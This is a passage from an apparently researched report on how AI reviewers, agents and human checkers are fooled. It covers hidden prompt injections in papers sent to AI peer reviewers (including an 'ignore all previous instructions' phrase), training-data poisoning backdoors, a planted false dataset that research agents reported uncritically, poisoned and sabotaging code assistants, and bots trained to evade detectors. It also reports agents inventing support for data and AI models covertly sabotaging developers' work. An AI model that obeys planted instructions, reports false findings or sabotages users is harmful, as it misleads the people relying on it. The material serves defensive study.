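| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

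The last column exaggerates the benefit of improving the instruction, because it uses the highest score a paper received in any round. Even so, most of the models gave nearly perfect scores to papers that people had found mediocre.

A crude command to ignore all previous instructions and write only a positive review raised the score GPT-5 gave by just 0.05 points. Text that looked like official review guidelines, with a list of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention, raised it by 1.24. An author who doesn't know which model will review the paper can refine the instructions on a different one, with mixed results. Instructions refined on Gemini raised GPT-5's score by about one point, while those refined on DeepSeek raised it by 0.15.

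Zhou and colleagues then asked DeepSeek to look for hidden instructions before it scored each paper. It detected 99 of the 100, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the normal 7.06. However, 25 papers still scored at least 1.5 points more than they would have without hidden text, and 17 scored at least 1.5 points less, as if the model had penalized them. Detecting the instructions was not enough to produce fair scores. The results improved when one model removed the suspicious text and another scored the cleaned paper. This method caught 97 of the 100 instructions, left three papers with inflated scores and penalized none.

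These instructions had not been written to avoid detection. When Zhou and colleagues asked an AI model to write instructions that would avoid it, DeepSeek's combined check detected only 24 of 100, and 30 papers gained more than 1.5 points. Five of those 30 gained that much even though DeepSeek had detected the instruction.

Hidden white text works only on systems that extract text from the file, not on those that read an image of each page, as a person does. But authors can also influence AI reviewers with visible text, which a check for hidden instructions would not catch. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two AI reviewers favoured papers from prestigious institutions, penalised cautious wording and gave way to confident replies that contained no new evidence.

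It can also be hard to say what counts as manipulation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, and point out that a better score for the same science may simply reflect clearer writing. They also warn that tests with fixed attacks overstate how reliable AI reviewers will be once authors can try different versions, as happened with DeepSeek's detection rate.

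### Planting documents in training data

Attackers can also poison a language model's training text, much of which developers collect from the public web.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%, to poison the model. Large models would then be hard to poison because they train on so much text. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

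Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that far fewer poisoned documents are enough. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

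With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. In another, they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

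The finding makes backdoors look much easier to plant, but it doesn't show how many documents a more useful attack on a leading model would take. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and go through a great deal of additional training. Gibberish is also easy to notice. A backdoor that made a code assistant insert a subtle flaw would be more useful to an attacker, but it might be harder to teach. Ordinary tests would probably miss both kinds of backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

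### A planted dataset and AI research agents

Many AI systems also search a collection of documents or the web, add what they find to the user's question, and base the answer on both. An attacker can therefore target such a system without changing the model, by planting a document for it to find. Some of these attacks target a collection that the system is known to search, and others include an instruction for the model. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether false data with a misleading description would be enough on its own.

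Researchers asked three AI research agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to investigate five topics. For each topic, they had altered a copy of a real dataset and uploaded it to a data-sharing site, in private storage that looked public to the agents. For example, one dataset about discrimination in hiring ended in 2021. The researchers added invented studies from later years to make discrimination appear to be getting worse or, in another version, declining, and wrote a description that supported this conclusion. They never mentioned a dataset in their questions to the agents.

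The agents downloaded the false data in 84% of 450 runs. They reported false results without warning in 49.6% of all runs. Codex did so in 31% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Gemini in 62%. It made no measurable difference whether the false data contradicted the genuine finding or exaggerated it. The download rate may be higher than it would be on the open internet, because the agents had instructions to start with a search tool that covered the four sites used in the experiment.

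Agents noticed a problem in only 27 runs, or 6%. In 23 of these they blamed poor methods or reporting errors, and in four they recognised manipulation. For instance, the false dataset on immigration and birth rates came with unsupported claims that one caused the other. Some agents objected that correlation does not prove causation, but didn't ask why anyone had made them.

When a dataset looks odd, an honest mistake is usually a better guess than a deliberate fake. If one dataset in ten contains a serious mistake, one in a thousand is fake, and both look equally odd, then an odd dataset is 100 times more likely to contain a mistake than to be fake. But an agent that assumes a mistake may correct it or add a warning and keep using the rest of the data. If the dataset is fake, the agent should discard all of it, including the parts that look fine. The usual prompts also gave the agents no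 reason to consider an adversary.

Having both datasets did not always help the agents, and some used the false description to criticise the genuine data. One agent wrote that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study (one whose plan is published in advance), although nothing in the files indicated this. A reader of the final report would have seen this as a reason to trust that dataset.

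Asking for a critical analysis reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. Much of this improvement came from agents that never found the dataset, or dropped it because it did not suit their method. The agents did not become reliably better at recognising that it was fake.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two remedies with another 450 runs. Telling the agents to act as careful, critical scientists raised detection to 31%, but 17% of the reports still presented false results without a warning. A detailed audit worked much better. It required agents to look for papers that cited the data, check its popularity, look for odd statistics, compare it with related datasets and consider whether someone had manipulated it. Agents detected a problem in 77% of these runs, and none of the 150 reports presented false results without a warning, though the true rate of such reports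 could be as high as about 2%. About 9% of reports contained some false results alongside a warning or a partial detection.

Comparison with related datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent considered the data risky, followed by odd statistics. This fits the earlier argument about independent cues, since the attacker wrote the description but did not control other people's data. However, an attacker who expected the audit could plant several datasets that agree with one another. In three cases, the audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset because the data had real oddities.

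Different agents often noticed different things. When instructed to be critical, a single agent detected the problem 31% of the time, but at least one of the three did so 72% of the time. If their detections had been fully independent, that figure would have been 67%. Running several agents would therefore catch more fakes but also raise more false alarms.

### What reaches the reviewer

Someone who has to approve the result of such an attack may have a lot to look at or almost nothing. Ana can inspect the promoted lamp, read its description and compare prices, but she would need the shop's records of who rated it to find out why it ranked first.

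A recruiter or editor can find a hidden instruction in a few seconds by copying all the text out of the file, but few would think to do this if the page looked normal. They may also catch the error by judging the résumé or paper themselves, but then they have done the work that the software was supposed to save them. Someone who reads only the AI's summary sees a high score and sensible reasons for it.

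A report based on false data can still have correct calculations, tables, references and a reasonable conclusion. To find the problem, a scientist has to open the dataset, ask where its rows came from and compare them with another source, but nothing in the report indicates that this is necessary. A backdoor in a language model is even harder to find, because the evidence is a few hundred documents in a training set that the user has never seen. The model's developers would have to search billions of words for a trigger phrase they don't know.

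## Experiments in which people look for the fake

Most detection experiments give people an easier task than finding false data behind a finished report. They see one item at a time, know that some are fake, and only have to say which. Even so, radiologists missed more than half of the fakes in two of the most informative tests.

### Synthetic chest X-rays

The detection and false-alarm rates used for the ordinary reviewer in the earlier calculations come from Wang and colleagues, who tested four radiologists. Each radiologist judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, in random order. Every image showed an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. The radiologists saw the patient's age, sex and main finding with each image, but did not know how many were synthetic.

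Two commercial image generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, produced the fakes in two ways. In the first, the generator received only a written description based on a real patient's report. In the second, it also received a healthy person's X-ray and added the disease to it. An intruder in a hospital's image store would probably prefer the second method, because it tends to preserve the ribs, the projection and the texture of a real image.

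Overall, the radiologists detected 45.0% of the fakes and accepted 92.4% of the real images, which gives the ordinary reviewer's d′ of about 1.3. They detected 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone (d′ of about 1.6), but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray (d′ of about 1.0).

The low detection rate also reflects a cautious criterion. With the same sensitivity and a criterion halfway between the two bell curves, the radiologists would have detected 74% of the fakes and called 26% of the real images synthetic. Instead, they called an image synthetic only when the evidence favoured this by nearly three to one. That rule would have been best if about a quarter of the images had been synthetic and both kinds of mistake had mattered equally. Such caution suits a hospital, where nearly every image is real, but four in five of the images in this experiment were synthetic. The radiologists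 were right in 55% of their judgements, while someone who called every image synthetic would have been right 80% of the time.

The radiologists differed widely in how many fakes they detected. Of the 640 fakes based on a real X-ray, the least experienced radiologist, with four years in the job, detected 12%. The others, with 13, 16 and 20 years, detected 51%, 30% and 43%, respectively. Their judgements of these fakes agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.13), so a second reader would catch some of the fakes the first missed, but would also add false alarms.

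Wang and colleagues then retested each radiologist on the fakes he or she had missed, but only those based on real X-rays. Each fake appeared beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and the radiologist had to pick the fake. The radiologists chose correctly 79.1% of the time for the GPT images and 84.4% for the Gemini images, compared with 50% for guessing. Two radiologists were right more than 90% of the time.

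Part of this improvement comes from the form of the question. A radiologist who knows that exactly one of two images is fake cannot call both real, so the criterion no longer matters. The bell-curve model predicts that the radiologists would have chosen correctly about 66% of the time if they had only compared their impressions from the first test. They did considerably better, so the real image probably helped them notice something new, such as a difference in texture or noise. A second look may also have helped. Hospitals rarely have a matching real image. A patient's own earlier X-ray might serve the same purpose, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

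### Mammograms altered to fool software and specialists

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested altered mammograms on both a diagnostic model and people, whereas the synthetic chest X-rays did not have to fool a model first. They trained software to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. The model had classified 363 real test images correctly, but it changed its classification for the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). The altered images fooled it in 42 of 44 cases where cancer was removed and 209 of 319 where it was added.

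These fakes resemble decoys more than evasion attacks, because the model's diagnosis was wrong for the patient but often correct for the fake image. A radiologist who believed the image was real might well reach the same diagnosis.

Five breast-imaging specialists labeled each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They detected between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The images came from the same collection as the model's test images, but the two sets were not identical.

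Before this test, the specialists had judged 100 mammograms without knowing that all of them were real. Each specialist failed to accept between 8% and 47% of them as real, so people who look for fakes can find many where there are none. The specialists accepted a larger share of the real images when half of the set was fake. One went from accepting 60% to accepting 94%, perhaps because she could compare the real images with the altered ones.

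Each specialist next studied 100 training examples, which showed a real mammogram, its altered version and a third picture of the difference between them. Nobody explained what to look for. The specialists then judged 440 new images, again half of them fake.

| Specialist (years of experience) | Fakes detected before and after training | Real images not accepted, before and after | Minutes spent, before and after |
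|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 6%, 15% | 61, 80 |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 35%, 51% | 100, 130 |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 0%, 3% | 57, 65 |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 6%, 5% | 51, 46 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 39%, 35% | 136, 128 |

After the training, average detection of fakes rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images that the specialists did not accept rose from 17% to 22%. Specialist 2 became more suspicious of all images but no better at telling real from fake, and Specialist 5 got worse. Specialist 3 improved most clearly, but a greater willingness to call images fake could also explain her gain, because she rejected almost no real images before the training and a few afterwards.

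Zhou and colleagues consider some extra false alarms tolerable because checking a real image again is a small burden. However, specialist 2 failed to accept half of the real mammograms after training, which would mean many extra checks.

The training showed fakes beside their originals, much like the paired test with chest X-rays. Whatever the specialists noticed in these pairs mostly did not help them when they no longer had the original for comparison. Explaining the differences might have worked better than showing the pictures alone.

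Specialists who looked longer weren't better at detecting fakes either. Before the training, specialist 5 spent about 19 seconds on each image and could barely tell real from fake, while specialist 4 spent seven seconds and had the best detection rate. A long look is therefore not a sign of a reliable judgement. This doesn't prove that extra time is useless, since slow readers may have been slow because they found the task hard.

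### Radiologists who did not know about the fakes

Two other studies tested radiologists first without a warning about fakes and then with one. In *CT-GAN* (2019), three radiologists diagnosed 80 lung CT scans, spending about ten minutes on each. They did not know that software had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed all the tumours from another 30.

The paper reports that the attack had a success rate of 99.2% for added tumours and 95.8% for removed ones. A count by patient from its detailed results, covering only the radiologists, shows that they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of healthy patients with added tumours and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of patients whose tumours the software had removed. They judged that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise near one removed tumour.

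The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the tampering in 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added tumours but only to 90% for removed ones. (Radiology Today gives 60% and 87%, which may come from an earlier version of the paper.) The radiologists' judgements were 61% accurate for apparent tumours and 39% accurate for places that looked healthy. They recognised only 2 of 30 removals and reported a removal at 5 of 23 places where the software had changed nothing.

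These numbers are small, but the difference between adding and removing tumours makes sense. A radiologist can examine an added tumour, whereas a removed one leaves ordinary-looking tissue somewhere in a scan with hundreds of slices. The experts in Heuer's account had similar trouble noticing the branches missing from a diagram.

Crude fakes were much easier to spot. In a separate test, the researchers pasted pictures of real tumours into ten healthy scans without blending them into the surrounding tissue. One of the three radiologists examined these along with ten scans of real cancer and identified all ten fakes, but also called three of the real cancers fake. Reviewing the 20 scans took about two hours.

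Mickael Tordjman and colleagues made a similar comparison with X-rays from ChatGPT, published in the journal *Radiology* in 2026. In the first part, 17 radiologists from six countries rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that half of the images were synthetic. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, seven of the 17 noticed on their own that some of the images were AI-generated. News reports often give this as 41%, which is the share of radiologists, not a detection rate for images.

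Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. Years of experience made no difference. If the errors were evenly divided between real and synthetic images, 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35, almost the same as in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two groups may have been about equally good at the task, although the images came from different generators.

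Tordjman described the fakes as "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, very straight spines and unusually clean fractures. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that diagnoses were still about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic images. A correct diagnosis therefore does not show that the X-ray is genuine.

When the radiologists in both studies were warned about fakes, their task also changed from making diagnoses to looking for fakes. Their improvement may be due as much to the new task as to knowing that fakes existed. A hospital that warned its radiologists would still need them to make diagnoses.

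### Faces, photographs and product reviews

People without professional training do no better on everyday material. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted photographs into real and AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, though Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult images. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, 2022), accuracy was 62% on unselected faces from an older generator. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%, but people felt equally sure about the easy and the difficult ones. Simple interventions did not significantly improve accuracy.

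Such percentages go out of date as generators improve. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists were 61.2% accurate overall. They easily identified images from an older kind of generator, which left visible flaws, but struggled with those from a newer kind. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on where people look, found the same trend across several kinds of fake. It also found no way of looking that reliably separates real faces from synthetic ones. The mammogram and CT results, from 2021 and 2019, therefore probably overstate how well specialists would do against current fakes.

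Text offers fewer flaws to look for. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 adults in Britain to imagine they worked in quality assurance at Amazon. Each judged 50 reviews of household goods. Half were real Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT wrote the other half after being told to include slang, uneven sentences and occasional typos.

Participants were 50.8% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. They called 35.8% of the fake reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones, so their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.04. Neither their confidence nor the time they spent on each review was measurably related to their accuracy. Over the 50 reviews, they became very slightly more accurate but less confident.

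The more stars a review gave, the more likely participants were to call it fake, whether or not it was. This rule of thumb did not help them, because the fakes gave slightly fewer stars on average than the real reviews. It is reasonable in a real shop, where most fake reviews are positive, but it would miss a seller's fake complaints about a rival, as in the demoting attack on the lamp.

Seven language models did even worse, identifying about 9% of the fakes, mostly because they labelled nearly everything real. The model that had written the fakes recognised one in 75 attempts. A shop could not rely on these models to correct its customers' mistakes.

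Meng and colleagues tested whether people can tell AI writing from human writing, which is not quite the same as telling dishonest reviews from honest ones. People can also write dishonest reviews for money, and some of the "real" Amazon reviews may have been written this way. A shop could instead check whether the reviewer bought the product, a test that doesn't depend on the review's wording.

### Bots trained to evade a detector

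Unlike the fakes in these tests of photographs and reviews, the bots in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) had to get past an automatic detector. In the experiment the paper analysed, an AI system ran 80 of the 305 accounts on a test social network and used them to promote opinions on topics such as a wealth tax. The system had learned in simulations to win influence while avoiding suspension by a detector. It could change what the bots posted, whom they followed and when they stayed quiet.

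The other 225 accounts belonged to paid participants, of whom 86 were active. For five days they used the network and reported accounts they suspected, with a bonus for accurate reports. Nobody told them whether they had been right.

Together they reported 77 accounts, 42 of them bots and 35 of them people. They thus caught 53% of the bots and wrongly accused 16% of the human participants. Both figures are hard to interpret. Three quarters of the bots began in reserve, and a bot that never posted was unlikely to arouse suspicion. Most of the human participants also did little on the network, so others had little reason to report them.

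Accounts that participants reported several times were more likely to be bots than those reported once. Bots made up 47% of the accounts reported once, 63% of those reported twice, and six of the seven reported four times. The participants did not improve measurably over the five days, which is unsurprising because they received no feedback.

People and automatic detectors largely suspected different accounts, and their agreement was close to chance, with kappa values between 0 and 0.09. This fits the earlier argument about evasion attacks, since behaviour that evades a detector need not look normal to a person. However, some of the detectors called almost every account a bot, and such a detector would show little agreement with anyone. Combining human reports with machine predictions worked better than using either alone, but La Gatta and colleagues first retrained the detectors on data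 from the same experiment, which a platform facing a new campaign would not yet have.

### How far these rates apply to a reviewer

The tests differ from one another, and from ordinary review, in ways that affect the results.

| Items | Share of fakes | What people knew | What the fakes were made to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 80% | Some were synthetic | Look like a given disease |
| Mammograms | 50% | They had to judge whether images were real | Change the diagnosis by software and people |
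| CT scans, first part | 75% | Nothing about the tampering | Change the diagnosis |
| CT scans, second part | 50% | How the attack worked in outline | Change the diagnosis |
| ChatGPT X-rays | 50% | Nothing at first, then that some were synthetic | Look like a real X-ray |
| Product reviews | 50% | Some were AI-written | Read like a customer's review |
| Bots | 26% | They should report suspected bots | Spread opinions and evade a detector |

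Fakes made up at least a quarter of the items in every test, and usually half or more. A reviewer at work may see only one fake in a thousand items. At that frequency, and with the error rates measured for chest X-rays, a radiologist would reject about 170 real images for every fake caught. Few hospitals would tolerate this for long, so radiologists would probably start rejecting fewer images and miss more fakes.

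In most of these tests, people also knew to look for fakes. The first part of the CT trial comes closest to ordinary work. In that part, three radiologists examined 60 altered scans each and reported almost nothing unusual. People who are not looking for fakes may therefore detect almost none, even if people who are looking detect 45%.

The formula for review uses the detection rate for fakes that have already fooled the machine. None of these studies reports that rate, but the mammogram results give a rough range. If 69% of the fakes fool the model and the average specialist detects 46% of all fakes, the specialist could detect between 22% and 67% of those that fooled the model. The rate is lowest if the images that fool the specialist and the model overlap as much as possible, and highest if they overlap as little as possible.

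The true figure depends on which features the fake copies. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues blurred mammograms by different amounts and showed them to ten radiologists and to AI models. For masses and other changes in soft tissue, the models did worse on blurred images, but the radiologists were not affected. The models had relied on fine detail that radiologists ignore, much of it outside the areas that radiologists found suspicious. An attacker could alter this detail to fool the model without fooling a radiologist. For tiny calcium deposits, both did worse on blurred images, so Makino and colleagues could not tell whether people and models used different features.

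Zhou and colleagues' fakes changed the visible signs of cancer, which both radiologists and software use. That makes the two more likely to misjudge the same images and points towards the lower end of the range, but only an image-by-image comparison could confirm this.

### Decoys and altered satellite images

No public experiment appears to have measured both how often trained observers recognise decoys or altered overhead images and how often they mistake genuine ones for fakes. Research on fake satellite pictures has concentrated on detection by software. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) compares two kinds of detector using about 134,000 real and synthetic images, and reports accuracies of 95.1% and 87.0%. The paper points out that many cues to fake faces, such as skin texture and blinking, do not exist in satellite images. Tests with faces are therefore a poor guide to what an image analyst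 would notice.

A photograph of an inflatable launcher contains no oddly smooth texture or other trace of an image generator, so the observer has to notice something wrong with the object or its surroundings, such as a sagging barrel or missing tracks behind a heavy vehicle. A useful experiment would photograph real launchers and decoys from the same height and in the same light, run the pictures through detection software, and show analysts the ones it identified as launchers. Armies may have run such tests and kept the results secret, since an enemy could use them to choose better decoys.

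## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI advice

Reviewers at work usually have to accept or reject a recommendation, not say whether an item is fake. In several experiments, researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice and measured how many followed it. Officer cadets gave up about one in ten of their right answers, while programmers with a poisoned code assistant lost most of their secure answers for three of the four security flaws tested. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether people had first formed their own answer and whether they could check the advice.

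### Advice that comes after a first judgement

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest public experiment to the officer's task. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. A guide showed how the two sides' aircraft differed in wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change the first answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

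The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. Horowitz and Kahn had tested them in 2022 as part of a sample of 9,000 adults and published the results in 2024.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
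| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The first row covers all the easier rounds with AI advice, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. The advice was right in about half of these, so nobody could make this mistake in those rounds. The second row is more useful here because it covers only rounds with wrong advice, and so gives the risk when the AI is wrong. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice.

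Most of the "rejections" of good advice in the third row were probably cases of agreement, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the row as showing that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, so a cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed seems to count as rejecting the advice. If such cases weren't counted as rejections, the cadets would have rejected nearly 90% of all right advice, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% right in practice.

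The same definition affects the results for wrong advice, because people who have already made the wrong choice cannot switch to it. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right alone, and *s* the chance that wrong advice changes a right answer. The chance of switching to the wrong answer is then *p*·*s*. If nobody abandons an answer that the advice supports, the chance of ending with the wrong answer is

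(1 − *p*) + *p*·*s*

If both groups were as accurate before the advice as they were during practice, wrong advice led the cadets to change about 11% of their right answers to wrong ones (8.3/77) and the public to change 35% (18.2/52). After wrong advice, about 31% of the cadets' answers and 66% of the public's would have been wrong. Most of these answers would have been wrong before the advice too.

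The public's practice score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect a difference in skill at recognising aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, and many people got used to AI chatbots in between.

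Cadets switched more often if they had read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than if it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person hardly mattered. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater trust in the tested adviser as well calibrated, which is reasonable when test results predict accuracy. But a good decoy can cause a well-tested system to give a wrong answer, and people are then more likely to believe that answer because of the system's record.

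An enemy would also look for aircraft that people find hard to tell apart, where *p* is low and advice is hard to check, rather than choose errors at random. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people handle ordinary machine errors than of how they would handle a deception.

Wrong AI advice can mislead people even when they make their own judgment first. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They chose who they thought was telling the truth, then saw an AI system's guess and could switch to it. When the AI was right only 20% of the time and participants weren't told this, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy relied on it less, and their answers did not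 get worse.

The same experiment offers some evidence of correlated error between people and GPT-4. To create the poor adviser, Bhattacharya and colleagues mostly chose transcripts on which GPT-4 had guessed wrong. People working alone also scored below chance (33%) on these transcripts, and did better on those used for the more accurate advisers.

### Advice that comes before people have an answer

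Programmers often ask an AI assistant for code before writing any themselves. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested what they do when the assistant's model is poisoned. The study divided 30 professional developers, with ten years of experience on average, into three groups of ten. One group used a generation tool, which writes a whole passage of code from a description. Another used a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. The third had no AI tool.

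The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, look up records in a database and find the internet address of a website. The researchers had trained the model to suggest four flaws, and did not tell the developers:

- an encryption key written into the program, where anyone who obtains the code can read it
- a weak encryption mode, which leaves patterns in the encrypted data
- a database query into which an attacker can insert commands
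- a setting that can let an attacker run commands on the computer

| Flaw | Accepted from generation tool | Accepted from completion tool | Vulnerable code with generation tool | Vulnerable code with completion tool | Vulnerable code with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 90% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak mode | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query | 90% | 30% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
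| System command | 70% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the database task, developers accepted the poisoned suggestion 90% of the time, but 90% of those working without a tool also wrote vulnerable code, so the attack may have added nothing. It probably had a large effect on the other flaws. Compared with the group without a tool, the group with the generation tool gave about 63% fewer secure answers for the system command, 78% fewer for the encryption mode, and none for the key.

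With about ten people in each group, these percentages are rough. The study also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so its results cannot separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using AI. Unpoisoned assistants write insecure code too. In earlier research that Oh and colleagues cite, about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, a code assistant, were vulnerable.

Developers with the generation tool usually skimmed the code, ran it and submitted it if the output looked right. Flawed code passes this test, because a program with a fixed key still encrypts the data. Developers with the completion tool mostly began by searching the web and often pasted in code they found, which did not trigger the tool's suggestions. They accepted less poisoned code partly because they used the tool less, so their lower rate is weak evidence that they were more suspicious.

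One member of the completion group had chosen a secure encryption mode but then ran into an unrelated error. When the tool suggested the weak mode, he accepted it. In the generation group, one developer wrote her own code for the system command without consulting the tool. She had noticed in the database task that the tool's suggestion kept her from considering other solutions.

Each group included four security specialists. A count from the study's detailed results shows that specialists using the generation tool accepted 11 of 16 poisoned flaws, while the other developers accepted 22 of 24. With the completion tool, specialists accepted 9 of 16 and the others 4 of 24. The groups are too small to show that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but the results do not suggest that it reliably protects them.

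*Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes two ways an attacker can tamper with an assistant without poisoning its training data: custom instructions for ChatGPT and a malicious browser plug-in. People still seem to miss sabotage by much more capable assistants. *Coding With "Enemy"* paired more than 100 people with one of four recent models, and 94% of the developers failed to detect that the AI was sabotaging their work.

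Developers who use AI may also think about security later. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that attention to security was shifting from writing code to reviewing it. A reviewer then has to find problems that a careful programmer might have avoided.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately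 biased.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, equivalent to about 15% of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. The clinicians lost a much smaller share than the developers, perhaps because they had the patient's full record and were used to making such diagnoses themselves.

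A hospital might not notice if such an attack harmed one group of patients, because its overall accuracy could still improve. If the model were biased for a share *q* of patients and behaved normally for the rest, average accuracy would stay above the level without AI as long as 2.9 × (1 − *q*) exceeded 11.3 × *q*, which holds until *q* reaches about 20%.

### Explanations that support a wrong answer

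Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each prediction, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights sometimes pointed to something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which a clinician could have taken as a warning. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 points without them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the range of uncertainty runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with explanations, so a useful benefit remains possible.

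Those explanations accurately showed what the model had used, but an attacker could instead write explanations to persuade. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions each, from subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. Each came with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded those that seemed least trustworthy, as an attacker might. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

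| | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Trust based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Hard questions | 4.52 | 4.72 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which trust hardly fell. That row covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants based mainly on the explanation. Participants presumably relied on the explanation when they knew too little to judge the answer itself, so these are the cases in which an error is hardest to notice. Including the ratings based on people's own knowledge increases the gap in trust from 0.06 to about 0.4 points. On easy questions, the gap was 1.3 points.

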